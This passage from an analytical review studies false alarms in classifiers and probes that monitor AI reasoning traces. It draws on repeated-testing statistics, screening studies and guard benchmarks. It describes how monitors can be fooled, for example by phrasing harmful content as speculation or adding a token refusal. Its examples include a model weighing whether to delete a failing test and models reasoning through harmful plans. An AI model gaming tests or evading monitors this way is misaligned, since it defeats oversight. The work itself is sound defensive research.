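Statisticians met this problem in clinical trials, where researchers may retest the results each time new data arrive and stop as soon as a test is significant. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated how often this practice finds an effect that doesn't exist. In their calculation, each test has a 5% false positive rate and uses all the data so far, much as each check of a trace uses all the text so far.

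| Number of tests | Chance of a false positive, accumulating data | Chance if the tests were independent |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | nearly 100% |

Because tests on accumulating data overlap, a hundred of them carry about the same chance of at least one false positive as nine independent tests. That chance is still more than seven times the 5% that a researcher might expect, and it rises towards 100% as the tests continue.

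The same mistake occurs in the monitoring of AI systems. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studied services that use one language model to grade another's output. If the grades fall, either the service has become worse or the grader has changed. To tell which, Li had the grader repeatedly re-score a fixed set of items that people had labelled. One method Li tested ran a standard significance test at the 5% level on a rolling window of recent scores at every new observation, without correcting for the repetition.

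This test raised an alarm in 75% of 60 simulated streams where nothing changed, and in 67% on a second dataset. Each stream contained about 240 re-scored items. When Li introduced a change, the test raised its alarm before the change in 16 of 60 streams on the first dataset and 10 of 60 on the second. A test designed for continuous checking had a false alarm rate of 3% on the first dataset.

The 75% figure corresponds to about 27 independent tests at the 5% level. It is well above the 37% to 53% that the 1969 calculations give for a similar number of tests on accumulating data. The rolling window probably explains much of the difference. As old scores drop out, the test comes to depend on entirely new data, which can produce new false alarms. By the same reasoning, a classifier that scores only the latest passage of a trace should accumulate false alarms faster than one that scores the whole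 trace so far, if both have the same false alarm rate per check.

### Safety guards on unfinished responses

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, directly measured how false alarms accumulate in classifiers for AI output. They built a guard that checks a response after each sentence and compared it with existing guards, including several designed to judge complete responses. They split each response at commas and full stops, then gave the guard each prefix, meaning the text from the beginning to a split. A safe response counted as a false alarm if the guard flagged any prefix. The share of safe responses flagged this way is the trace-level false alarm rate, which they call the streaming false positive rate.

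The paper's own test set, StreamSafe, contains 683 safe and 517 unsafe responses and covers the model's reasoning as well as its answer. The table also gives each guard's F1 score from judging the same responses only once, after they were complete.

| Guard | Safe responses flagged at any prefix | F1 on complete responses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 | 59.4% | 91.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 45.4% | 95.3 |
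| WildGuard | 45.2% | 95.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 27.1% | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.8% | 87.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4% | 95.8 |

The F1 scores limit how many complete safe responses each guard can have flagged. Even if WildGuard caught every unsafe response, its score of 95.4 means it flagged at most about 7% of the safe ones. When it checked every prefix, it flagged 45% of safe responses, at least six times as many. Llama Guard 3 flagged at most about 14% of safe responses when it checked only complete ones, and 59% when it checked every prefix.

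The F1 scores on complete responses barely predict how the guards perform on a stream. WildGuard and GPT-5.5 differ by 0.4 points, but WildGuard flagged six times as many safe responses as GPT-5.5 when the text arrived piece by piece.

The number of checks probably does not explain the whole increase. The responses that Yu and colleagues used to measure delays averaged only 16 pieces, and the guards were trained on complete responses but applied to partial ones. A response that describes how a scam works and then explains how to avoid it is safe when complete, but its first two sentences may look like instructions for the scam. Few training texts would have ended at such a point, so the guards' false alarm rate per check is probably higher on prefixes than on finished responses.

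Results from two guards in the same family suggest that designing a guard to judge text as it is generated greatly reduces false alarms. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which was designed this way, flagged 12.6% of the safe responses, compared with 45.4% for Qwen3Guard-Gen. Yu and colleagues trained their own guard on partial responses, and it averaged 7.4% across five test sets. That average implies about 4.8% on StreamSafe, although the guard had the advantage of training on other examples from the same dataset. They also trained a version on complete responses only, but they compared the two versions on how early they caught unsafe text, not on false alarms. Their experiment therefore does not separate the effect of unfamiliar prefixes from the effect of repeated checks.

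Training on partial text does not remove the problem entirely. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked people to mark the first unsafe token in 300 unsafe responses. Qwen3Guard-Stream and another guard trained with token-level labels tended to raise alarms before that token, which the researchers attribute partly to isolated keywords. Most tests count such an alarm as correct because the response later turns unsafe, but the same alarm would be false for a safe response that began with the same words.

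The rates also depend heavily on the test set. On the WildGuardTest set, WildGuard flagged 11% of safe responses at some prefix and Qwen3Guard-Gen flagged 8%. GPT-5.5 did well on StreamSafe but flagged 29% of safe responses on Safe-RLHF. Many of StreamSafe's safe responses answer requests that the researchers wrote to be potentially harmful, so they are much harder to recognize as safe than ordinary traffic. The 45% and 59% figures show how badly accumulation can affect a guard that looks accurate, but they don't predict the rates in a live service.

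### False positives over years of screening

Cancer screening studies provide much larger datasets on repeated testing. None of them concerns AI, so applying their results to reasoning traces is an inference.

Elmore and colleagues (1998), in *Ten-Year Risk of False Positive Screening Mammograms and Clinical Breast Examinations*, followed 2,400 women at a US health plan for ten years. About 6.5% of mammograms were false positives, and 23.8% of the women had at least one. The median woman had four mammograms, so the researchers extrapolated to ten and estimated a 49.1% risk of at least one false positive. If each mammogram had an independent 6.5% chance of being a false positive, the risk over ten would be 48.9%.

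Later studies used data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a US network of mammography registries. One analysis covered 169,456 women who had their first mammogram between the ages of 40 and 59, mostly on film. After ten years of annual screening, an estimated 61% would have been called back for more tests at least once despite not having cancer. Between 7% and 9% would have received a false-positive recommendation for a biopsy.

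Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, analysed almost 3 million mammograms from 903,495 women, excluding first mammograms, which have higher false positive rates. With annual digital mammography, 8.2% of examinations led to a false recall, and the estimated risk of at least one false recall in ten years was 56.3%. If the results of the ten examinations were independent, the risk would be 57.5%.

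That agreement is not strong evidence that mammograms are independent. The researchers excluded or adjusted for factors that the simple formula ignores, including death, cancer diagnoses and how long each woman stayed in the data. Their ten-year estimate for biopsy recommendations is 11.7%, although ten examinations at the raw rate of 1.0% could give at most 10%. The women also differed greatly in their risk of a false alarm. Among those in their forties who had annual screening with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, the ten-year risk was 31% for women with almost entirely fatty breasts and 67% for women with extremely dense ones.

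Correlation is easier to see in the PLCO trial, a US trial of screening for prostate, lung, colorectal and ovarian cancer. *Cumulative Incidence of False-Positive Results in Repeated, Multimodal Cancer Screening* (Croswell, Kramer and colleagues, 2009) covers 68,436 participants aged 55 to 74, each of whom could have up to 14 tests over three years. A positive result counted as false if the person was not diagnosed with the relevant cancer within three years. After 14 tests, the estimated risk of at least one false positive was 60.4% for men and 48.8% for women, and the risk of an invasive procedure because of a false positive was 28.5% for men and 22.1% for women.

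Croswell and colleagues also published the cumulative risk for each kind of test, which makes it possible to calculate an effective number of tests.

| Test, repeated four times | Risk after one test | Risk after four | Four independent tests | Effective number |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PSA blood test (men) | 5.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% | 2.5 |
| Chest X-ray (men) | 9.2% | 22.3% | 32.0% | 2.6 |
| Ovarian ultrasound (women) | 4.5% | 12.1% | 16.8% | 2.8 |
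| Rectal examination (men) | 6.4% | 17.6% | 23.2% | 2.9 |
| CA-125 blood test (women) | 1.3% | 4.2% | 5.1% | 3.3 |

White and Algeri treat each PSA test as an independent chance of a false positive, and their figures imply eight tests for a man who chooses routine prostate screening. Assuming independence probably overstates the lifetime risk of a false positive for tests like this one. The PSA test measures a protein that is often raised in men with prostate cancer, but some healthy men also have high levels year after year. Such a man will probably get his first false positive on his first test, and later ones don't add to his cumulative risk of having at least one.

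False positives from different tests were much closer to independent than those from repeats of the same test. By the fourth test, which usually completed the first round, 36.7% of men had had a false positive. Combining the rates for a first chest X-ray, bowel examination, PSA test and rectal examination as if they were independent gives 39.1%. For women, the observed rate was 26.2% and the calculated rate was 27.2%. If classifiers behave similarly, a second classifier for a different kind of harm would add nearly as many false alarms as the independence formula predicts, while running the same classifier more often would add fewer than predicted.

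### Checking less often

The simplest way to limit the accumulation of false alarms is to make fewer checks. Ho and colleagues estimated that the ten-year risk of a false recall was 56.3% for women who had digital mammograms every year and 38.1% for those who had them every two years. Switching to tomosynthesis, a better test, while keeping annual screening reduced the risk less, to 49.6%.

Halving the number of mammograms reduced the overall risk of a false recall by less than half, partly because the rate per examination was higher with the two-year interval (9.5%) than with the one-year interval (8.2%). Radiologists compare each mammogram with earlier ones, and more can change in two years than in one. In the consortium's earlier data, having previous images available halved the odds of a false recall. A classifier that checks every ten sentences might similarly raise more false alarms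 per check than one that checks more often, because each check would cover more new text.

A bowel cancer simulation in *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening* varied how often people were tested and the test's false positive rate. With a stool test that has a 2% false positive rate, about 18% of people who are free of growths at age 50 would have a false positive by age 74 if they were tested every two years. That share would rise to about 30% if they were tested every year, or to about 40% if they were still tested every two years but the test had a 5% false positive rate. Reducing the number of checks is therefore a poor substitute for a low false positive rate per check.

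Testing less often can also delay detection. In the consortium's earlier data on women in their forties, 24.6% of breast cancers found after a two-year interval were late-stage, compared with 21.3% after a one-year interval. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data were compatible with anything from a slight decrease in the late-stage share to an increase of nearly 8 percentage points.

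How much detection is lost by checking a reasoning trace less often depends on how misuse appears in the scores. If the score rises when the harmful part begins and stays high, checking every tenth sentence would catch the same traces, at most nine sentences later. If misuse produces only brief peaks, many would fall between checks. Suppose each of 200 checks has an independent 1.14% chance of catching a harmful trace, which gives a detection rate of 90%. Halving the number of checks to 100 reduces the running example's false alarms from 19,800 to about 9,950, but detection falls to 68%. Precision rises only from 0.45% to 0.68%.

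Later checks may also find less misuse than early ones. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* reports three rounds of a blood test for many cancers in a trial run with England's National Health Service. The test found 419 cancers in the first round, 261 in the second and 257 in the third, while false positives numbered 303, 257 and 304. Precision fell from 58% in the first round to 46% in the third. The first round presumably found cancers that had been developing for some time, leaving mainly new or previously missed ones for later rounds. Late checks of a trace could follow the same pattern if most detectable misuse is obvious early on.

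### Long traces and frequent users

False alarms also accumulate across one user's traces. If the trace-level false alarm rate is $f$ and a user sends $k$ independent harmless traces, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-(1-f)^k$. In the running example, where each user sends 50 traces, a trace-level rate of 2% means that about 64% of users would have at least one false alarm.

With a fixed threshold, a long trace is more likely to raise a false alarm than a short one, so people with difficult tasks are affected more. If each check has a 0.01% false alarm rate and the checks are independent, a trace with 20 checks has a 0.2% chance of a false alarm, and one with 2,000 checks has an 18% chance. A developer could correct for this by raising the threshold for longer traces, but this would not protect frequent users. Even if every trace had a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, someone whose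 requests produced 1,000 traces would have a 39% chance of at least one.

These user-level calculations assume that false alarms on different traces are independent, which is unlikely when the same person sends the requests. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, will send similar requests every day. In the PLCO trial, Croswell and colleagues found 1,014 people with five or more false positives. If the trial's roughly 50,000 false positives had been spread randomly among participants, about 64 people would have had that many. Some of this gap arose because men had more false positives than women and people took different numbers of tests, but some people were also persistently more likely to test positive.

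*Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms* identifies one such group. After ten mammography visits, the estimated risk of at least one false positive was 18.2% overall, but 45.2% for women with a history of a breast lump and 17.2% for women without one. Most women had no such history, so the overall figure was far below the risk for those who did. A developer who publishes only an average false alarm rate per user could likewise miss a group, such as security researchers, whose harmless work repeatedly sets off alarms.

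## Why harmless exploratory thoughts set off alarms

Checking a reasoning trace repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm, and the false alarm rate of a single check may already be high. Models restate dangerous requests, weigh bad options and imagine attacks before reaching harmless answers. A classifier that scores the trace mid-passage evaluates the alarming words before the model has written the sentence that would explain them.

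### Five kinds of harmless passage

Each invented example below has a sentence that could set off an early check and later text that would correct the mistake.

| What the model is doing | Where an early check goes wrong | Later text that corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Restating the request | "The user wants to open someone else's phone without the passcode." | "I should decline and suggest asking the owner." |
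| Quoting a policy to apply it | "Not allowed: production steps or ingredients for nerve agents." | "This question is about treating exposure, so I can answer it." |
| Considering an action and rejecting it | "I could make the failing test pass by deleting it." | "That would hide the bug, so I'll fix the function." |
| Imagining an attacker | "An attacker would email a fake invoice from the director's address." | "Staff should therefore confirm new bank details by phone." |
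| Using language shared by attack and defence | "Next, extract the password hashes and run the cracker overnight." | "Anyone whose password it recovers will have to choose a new one." |

A model can hardly refuse a request without first working out what it is, so restatements are difficult to avoid. Sometimes the task requires the model to write something sensitive. *K2-V2* (2025), a technical report on an open language model, describes a test in which the model must decide whether a user has entered the correct password. The model sometimes writes the real password in its trace while comparing the two. This is harmless if only the developer can read the trace, but a user who can read it learns the password even when the model's answer is correct.

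The correction may also come too late for the classifier. In a case from *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026), a model reasoned that a secluded place would suit a physical confrontation because there would be fewer witnesses. Its answer then advised against physically confronting a neighbour. If the correction appears only in the answer, a classifier that stops the model during its reasoning prevents the correction from being written.

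Some harmless traces contain no correction. For example, a penetration tester's client may have given permission in the original instructions, and the model has no reason to repeat this while it works. A classifier that reads the trace without the instructions can't tell the tester from a criminal.

### What an unfinished trace leaves out

Let $x_t$ be the text up to check $t$. The best possible score at that check is

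$$s_t = P(\text{harmful}\mid x_t),$$

the share of all traces beginning with $x_t$ that turn out to be harmful. Better training can bring a classifier closer to this share, but no training can separate two traces whose text is still the same.

Suppose that 50 of the 100 misuse traces in the running example describe an attack by sentence 40, and that 5,000 of the harmless traces do so in much the same words. If the classifier flags all of these traces, about 1% of its alarms are correct. By sentence 60, 4,900 of those harmless traces have turned to defence, and five of the misuse traces appear to have done so too. If the classifier waits until then and flags only the remaining 145 traces, 45 of its alarms, or 31%, are correct. Waiting removes 98% of the false alarms, but the classifier misses five cases of misuse and lets the other 45 run for 20 more sentences.

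Streaming guards often cannot wait for more text before making a judgment. *FreoStream* (2026) defines the task as judging each token from the request and the text so far, and blocking the response as soon as one token counts as unsafe. It identifies the lack of future text as a weakness of such guards.

Training can add further errors because many datasets have only one label for a whole exchange. *Kelp* (2025) explains how this affects guards that halt a response at the first token they score as harmful. If training applies the label only at the last token, earlier scores are unconstrained, and one stray high score is enough to halt a harmless response. Applying the label at every token instead raises the scores of harmless openings, which Cunningham and colleagues changed their training to avoid.

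### Training on prefixes, hard negatives and uncertainty

The most direct remedy is to train on unfinished text. Yu and colleagues trained their guard first on complete conversations and then on prefixes. For unsafe responses, they mostly used prefixes ending near the point where the harm begins. For safe responses, they chose the stopping points evenly, so the training included harmless text cut off at awkward points.

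*Kelp* trains a classifier to treat the first tokens of a response as benign and to give the last tokens the response's own label. It also assumes that once text has become harmful, later text should not make it safe again. This is sensible for an answer that the user reads as it appears, but less so for reasoning, where a model may consider a harmful plan and then reject it.

More detailed labels don't guarantee better timing. The two guards that Fang and colleagues found raising alarms too early were both trained on token-level labels. Their own guard, which uses no such labels, tended to raise its alarm close to where people had marked the start of the harm. However, all 300 responses in that comparison were unsafe, so the results don't show which guard would raise fewer false alarms on safe responses.

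Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, labelled each prefix of a reasoning trace by the answer it led to rather than by its content. They cut each trace after every sentence, had the model answer from that point, and used an automatic judge to decide whether the answer was harmful. A prefix that mentions a harmful plan is therefore labelled harmless if the model would refuse from there. The method takes a lot of compute, since a trace of 200 sentences needs 200 extra answers.

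Developers can also add hard negatives, harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. *AutoMonitor-Bench* tried something similar by fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-8B, on secure and insecure code. The model's false alarm rate on secure code fell from 39.5% to 2.9%, and its miss rate on insecure code from 14.8% to 0.3%.

The improvement did not carry over to other misbehaviour. On coding tasks where the misbehaviour was gaming the evaluation, the false alarm rate fell from 46.6% to 1.0%, but the miss rate rose from 43.3% to 89.9% because the monitor had almost stopped flagging anything. Fine-tuning the monitor instead on question-answering examples in which a model gives in to a misleading hint raised its false alarm rate on secure code to 76.3%. Hard negatives probably help most with the kinds of harmless text that a developer thinks to include.

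A classifier could also have an "uncertain" label for passages that may be either harmful or harmless. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tests a version of this idea on a guard for answers about text and images. When the guard passed on the half of cases it was least confident about, its error rate on the rest was 5.5%, compared with 17.2% on all cases. These figures imply that it was wrong on about 29% of the cases it passed on, so most of its uncertain judgements were correct.

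Referring half of all traffic would be impractical for a large service, but when a trace is unfinished, the monitor can respond to an "uncertain" result by reading further before seeking a second judgement. The same guard also shows a limit of this approach, since nearly all its scores were close to one extreme or the other, leaving no room to set a threshold for a very low false alarm rate.

### How often unsafe thoughts come before safe answers

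Several studies confirm that models write unsafe thoughts before safe answers. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 models was less safe than their final answers on most of the benchmarks it used. *Chain of Risk* (2026) calls it a "leak" when a model explores unsafe details and then refuses. It also describes the reverse, an "escape", in which a model reasons innocently about a fictional game and then gives harmful recipes in its answer.

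Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, collected 5,000 sets of prompt, trace and answer from four models. Three other models labelled each part by majority vote, and rated 46% of the traces and 45% of the answers unsafe. These totals don't show how often an unsafe trace came with an unsafe answer, so the share of cases with an unsafe trace and a safe answer could be anything from 1% to 46%. More than half of the prompts were unsafe, and two of the four models had been edited to suppress refusals, so neither total represents ordinary traffic.

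Chan and colleagues tested the connection directly by running existing harmful-text classifiers on the traces and predicting a harmful answer whenever a classifier flagged the trace. For one 7-billion-parameter model, this method had F1 scores of 52 to 59 for identifying safe answers on three benchmarks. Guessing at random in proportion to the share of safe answers scored 24 to 33, and a probe on the model's activations scored 69 to 74. Harmful text in a trace is therefore some, but not strong, evidence of a harmful answer.

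These scores combine false alarms with misses, so they don't give a false alarm rate. The models were also unusually compliant, because their developers had fine-tuned them for mathematical reasoning without further safety training. On some test sets, about three quarters of their answers were unsafe. If a model refused more reliably, a larger share of its harmful-looking thoughts would presumably end in safe answers, so those thoughts would be even weaker evidence of misuse.

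Existing guards also perform worse on traces than on prompts or answers. Wu and colleagues tested 18 of them and found an average F1 of 75.8 on prompts, 70.5 on answers and 66.3 on traces. The guard with the best balance of errors on traces flagged 15.8% of safe traces, only slightly more than the 14.8% of safe answers it flagged. But the benchmark labels traces by the thoughts in them, whether or not the model goes on to help. In one example, a model describes ways to hide mace from airport security and then refuses to help. Flagging that trace counts as a correct detection, so the 15.8% excludes such flags, even though they would be false alarms for a classifier meant to stop only real misuse.

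### False alarms on complete text

Monitors also raise false alarms when they have the whole text, so missing context can't explain all of them. *AutoMonitor-Bench* contains 1,505 pairs of responses, each with one misbehaving and one benign response to the same task. Some of the responses include reasoning traces. The misbehaviour falls into three types: safety and permission violations, sycophancy and bias (such as adopting a wrong answer that the user suggested), and specification gaming, which means exploiting a loophole in how a task is scored.

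The researchers ran each monitor with two prompts. The first asked only for a yes-or-no judgement, and the second also asked the monitor to quote evidence for any misbehaviour. Each cell gives the false alarm rate for the first prompt, then the second.

| Monitor | Safety violations | Sycophancy and bias | Specification gaming | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29%, 37% | 25%, 55% | 50%, 68% | 32%, 50% |
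| DeepSeek-V3 | 47%, 69% | 21%, 15% | 65%, 74% | 41%, 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40%, 66% | 18%, 36% | 55%, 75% | 36%, 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52%, 47% | 14%, 11% | 47%, 48% | 39%, 36% |

Three of the four monitors had their highest false alarm rates on specification gaming. To elicit this behaviour, the researchers added temptations to the tasks, such as a bonus for finishing that day. A benign response ignores the temptation, but the temptation still appears in the text the monitor checks. Some of the false alarms may therefore be reactions to the task rather than to anything the model did.

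The evidence prompt raised the overall false alarm rate for three of the four monitors. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, misses fell from 15% to 7%, but false alarms rose from 36% to 58%. The researchers suggest that asking for quotations encourages monitors to over-interpret text that is easy to quote. The comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the evidence prompt also broadened the search to "misbehavior-driven features". The false alarms occurred despite instructions in the prompt to be conservative and to report no misbehaviour if the evidence was insufficient.

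Showing the monitors a few labelled examples had mixed results. Qwen3-14B's false alarm rate fell from 39% to 29%, with no change in its overall miss rate. GPT-4o-mini's false alarm rate rose from 32% to 48%, although its misses halved.

Security vocabulary may be another cause. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name, presents a detector for long agent sessions and describes two harmless sessions that it flagged. In one, a user asked an agent to disarm a home security system whenever the user's phone joined the Wi-Fi network. In the other, an agent read a file at the user's request and correctly warned that it looked like a webshell, a script that lets an intruder control a server. A conventionally fine-tuned model also flagged both sessions.

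The researchers attribute the false alarms to words such as "disarm" and "webshell", but the evidence is only suggestive. They picked the cases by hand, gave no rate, and did not report whether rewording the requests would remove the alarms. The label on the first case is also debatable, since a thief with the phone might be able to switch off the security system.

### A rule for sparing speculation

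Wang and colleagues tried to prevent false alarms on exploratory thoughts by writing rules into the prompt of their monitor, a general-purpose language model that checks for faulty reasoning. Under these rules, the monitor should judge only the newest step and should not flag speculation, hypotheses or self-questioning. Only statements presented as definite conclusions can count as errors, so a sentence beginning with "Maybe" does not count as one.

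The researchers did not compare the monitor with a version that lacked the rules, so the number of false alarms the rules prevent is unknown. Their main accuracy scores cover only reasoning that contains an error, so they don't measure how often the monitor flags fully correct reasoning. The researchers leave a systematic study of false alarms on varied correct reasoning to future work.

The rule would be riskier in a misuse classifier. "Maybe the total is 72" does no damage if the next step corrects it, but a workable recipe for a poison is just as dangerous with "maybe" in front of it if the user can read the trace. An attacker could also ask the model to phrase everything as speculation.

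### When the thought is the first warning

A classifier that ignores exploratory thoughts may miss the earliest evidence of real misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues point out that when models pretend to have acceptable goals, their traces often show the pretence, even if the models never take a harmful action. The instructions for *ReasoningShield* (2025), a classifier designed for traces, warn that a model may expose harmful content in its thinking before it refuses. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a finding that unsafe thoughts are the main cause of unsafe responses.

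*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) offers some experimental support for this view. It tested three Qwen3 models on about 2,000 harmful requests, with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised the share of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% in the smallest model, from 32.3% to 35.6% in the middle one and from 30.9% to 41.5% in the largest. Stopping a trace might therefore prevent some harm, though all three models gave harmful answers more than 30% of the time without reasoning.

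Unsafe thoughts can be poor evidence that a harmful answer is coming, even if they precede nearly every harmful answer. In the running example, if 90 of the 100 misuse traces and 1% of the harmless traces contain an explicit harmful plan, only about one in 112 traces with such a plan is misuse. A classifier that stops every trace containing a plan would provide early warning in 90 misuse cases but interrupt about 10,000 harmless traces.

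The best way to separate the two cases is to check whether the model commits to the plan. For an agent, the clearest sign of commitment is an action, such as deleting the failing test. A developer could monitor the agent more closely after a suspicious thought and interrupt it only when it tries to carry out the plan. In a chat where the user can't read the trace, the equivalent moment to interrupt is the start of the answer. This approach requires a monitor that can act before the harm occurs, which OpenAI's misalignment monitor can't guarantee.

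A stated rejection is weaker evidence than an action. Chan and colleagues show a trace in which a model recognises that a request is illegal and that it should not respond, then gives harmful instructions anyway. Hong and colleagues describe a response with a refusal under one heading and a plan for a hate-speech bot under another. Their fine-tuned comparison model judged the response safe. A classifier that lowered its score whenever it found a refusal would be easy to fool.

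Asking a monitor to predict the outcome, as *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* does, may not be enough either. Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-nano this task, and its F1 on one benchmark was 52.1, almost the same as the 51.8 of a classifier that only looked for harmful text. Human readers also did worse than the probe, and those who had studied labelled examples did worse than the rest.

Activations look more promising. The probe's F1 rose steadily from about 50 before it had seen any of the trace to between 75 and 80 at the end, and the researchers concluded that it needed about half the trace to predict reliably. They tested it only on predicting whether models would refuse harmful requests. It might not distinguish a security engineer's description of an attack from an attacker's.

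To find out, researchers would need pairs of traces that share a harmful-looking passage but end differently. The *HarmThoughts* dataset has some of the necessary detail because it includes behaviour labels for 56,931 sentences from 1,018 traces. But Kakkar and colleagues kept only traces that earlier annotators had marked as harmful or partially harmful, so the dataset can't show how often a classifier would flag harmless traces.

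## Averaging scores before raising an alarm

Some false alarms come from a harmless passage that looks harmful for several sentences, and others from a score that jumps on one word and falls back on the next. Developers can remove many of the second kind by averaging neighbouring scores before comparing them with the threshold, but this also slows the response to real misuse.

### The highest score rises with length

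A classifier that raises an alarm the first time a score crosses the threshold in effect judges each trace by its highest score. Fang and colleagues test streaming guards this way, counting a response as unsafe if the guard triggers at any time. But when scores are noisy, the highest one tends to rise with the number of scores.

Suppose scores on harmless text are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If $\Phi(m)$ is the chance that one score is below $m$, the chance that all $n$ scores are below $m$ is $\Phi(m)^n$. The median highest score is the value of $m$ that makes this chance one half.

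| Scores in the trace | Median highest score | Standard deviation of the average score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 2.70 | 0.07 |
| 2,000 | 3.39 | 0.02 |

The average score stabilises as the trace gets longer, while the highest score keeps rising. The rise is slow, but when the threshold is far out in the tail, even a small rise causes many more false alarms. A threshold of 3 would flag 2.7% of harmless traces with 20 scores and 93% of those with 2,000. Correlation between neighbouring scores slows the rise.

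Averaging over a short window reduces the effect of isolated jumps. The two invented traces below have the same first four scores, then diverge. The threshold is 0.75, and each average covers the latest four scores.

| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless trace, score | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Harmless trace, average | – | – | – | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
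| Harmful trace, score | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Harmful trace, average | – | – | – | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

With raw scores, both traces trigger an alarm at check 4. With averages, the harmless trace never gets above 0.35, and the harmful one triggers an alarm at check 7. The developer can remove most of that delay by lowering the threshold to 0.45, where the harmful trace triggers an alarm at check 5 and the harmless one still triggers none.

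The benefit depends on how closely the errors are related. If any two scores in a window of $M$ have correlation $\rho$, averaging multiplies the standard deviation by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)\rho}{M}}.$$

Averaging 16 scores reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.25 times that of a single score if the errors are independent, but only to 0.73 times if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. Averaging therefore reduces errors that fluctuate from one score to the next much more than errors that last as long as the averaging window.

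### Training a probe on averaged scores

Cunningham and colleagues built averaging into the training of a probe for Anthropic's models. At each token $t$, the probe computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, called a logit and written $z_t$. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a logit into a probability, so a logit of 0 means 50% and a logit of −3 means about 5%. During training, the researchers replace each logit with the average of the latest $M$, which they call a sliding-window mean:

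$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

They use $M=16$. If fifteen logits in the window are −3, the sixteenth would have to exceed 45 to bring the average above 0.

Training then adjusts the probe to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. Let $\ell_t$ be the loss at one position. It is $-\ln\sigma(\bar z_t)$ if the whole exchange is labelled harmful and $-\ln(1-\sigma(\bar z_t))$ if it is labelled harmless. Instead of averaging these losses equally, the researchers give more weight to positions with higher scores:

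$$L=\sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\ell_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

Here $T$ is the length of the exchange. The temperature $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. An example with four positions shows the effect.

| Averaged logits | Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---:|---:|
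| −3, −3, −3, 3 | Harmful | 2.30 | 0.07 |
| −3, −3, −3, 3 | Harmless | 0.80 | 3.03 |
| −3, −3, −3, −3 | Harmless | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the first row, a harmless opening leads to a harmful ending. With equal weights, nearly all the loss comes from the opening, which is the problem the researchers wanted to avoid. With softmax weights, the last position has over 99% of the weight, so rating the opening harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. In the second row, the same high score is a false alarm, and softmax weighting nearly quadruples the loss. In the third row, all positions have equal weight, so the probe still learns from the harmless opening.

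Once the probe is running, the researchers replace the window with an exponential moving average,

$$E_t=\alpha z_t+(1-\alpha)E_{t-1},$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the newest logit. This requires storing one number between tokens instead of the last 16 logits.

Cunningham and colleagues tested each part of the method by setting every probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They measured how many attacks succeeded in about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get past the safeguards. A probe with neither averaging nor softmax weighting let the most attacks through. Adding either one lowered the attack success rate, and using both lowered it the most, to about 1.4%. Performance was best with a window of around 16 tokens and got worse with much longer windows.

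Because the refusal rate was fixed, these tests show fewer misses, not fewer false alarms. A developer could raise the threshold to give up some of that improvement in return for fewer false alarms. Although the probe and the separate classifiers had equal refusal rates on ordinary conversations, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests.

Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) tests Anthropic's training objective on a different model, keeping the data and probe architecture fixed. Compared with equal weights, the objective raised the AUC from 0.923 to 0.948 for individual tokens and from 0.974 to 0.988 for whole responses, judged by their highest score. The test material included harmless openings with both harmless and harmful continuations. Both versions falsely flagged an average of 0.01% of responses to five sets of ordinary questions, including maths and coding, which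 left little room for improvement.

The report also criticises the objective because its weights depend on the probe's own predictions, so random high scores early in training may get too much weight. Ant Group's alternative starts with nearly equal weights and shifts towards softmax weights as the predictions spread out. It raised the token-level AUC only from 0.9478 to 0.9481, so the problem appears to have been minor in this test.

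### Probe designs on very long inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a probe to combine evidence from many tokens. Their probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones, including harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers did not monitor reasoning or test whether a probe could flag a response partway through.

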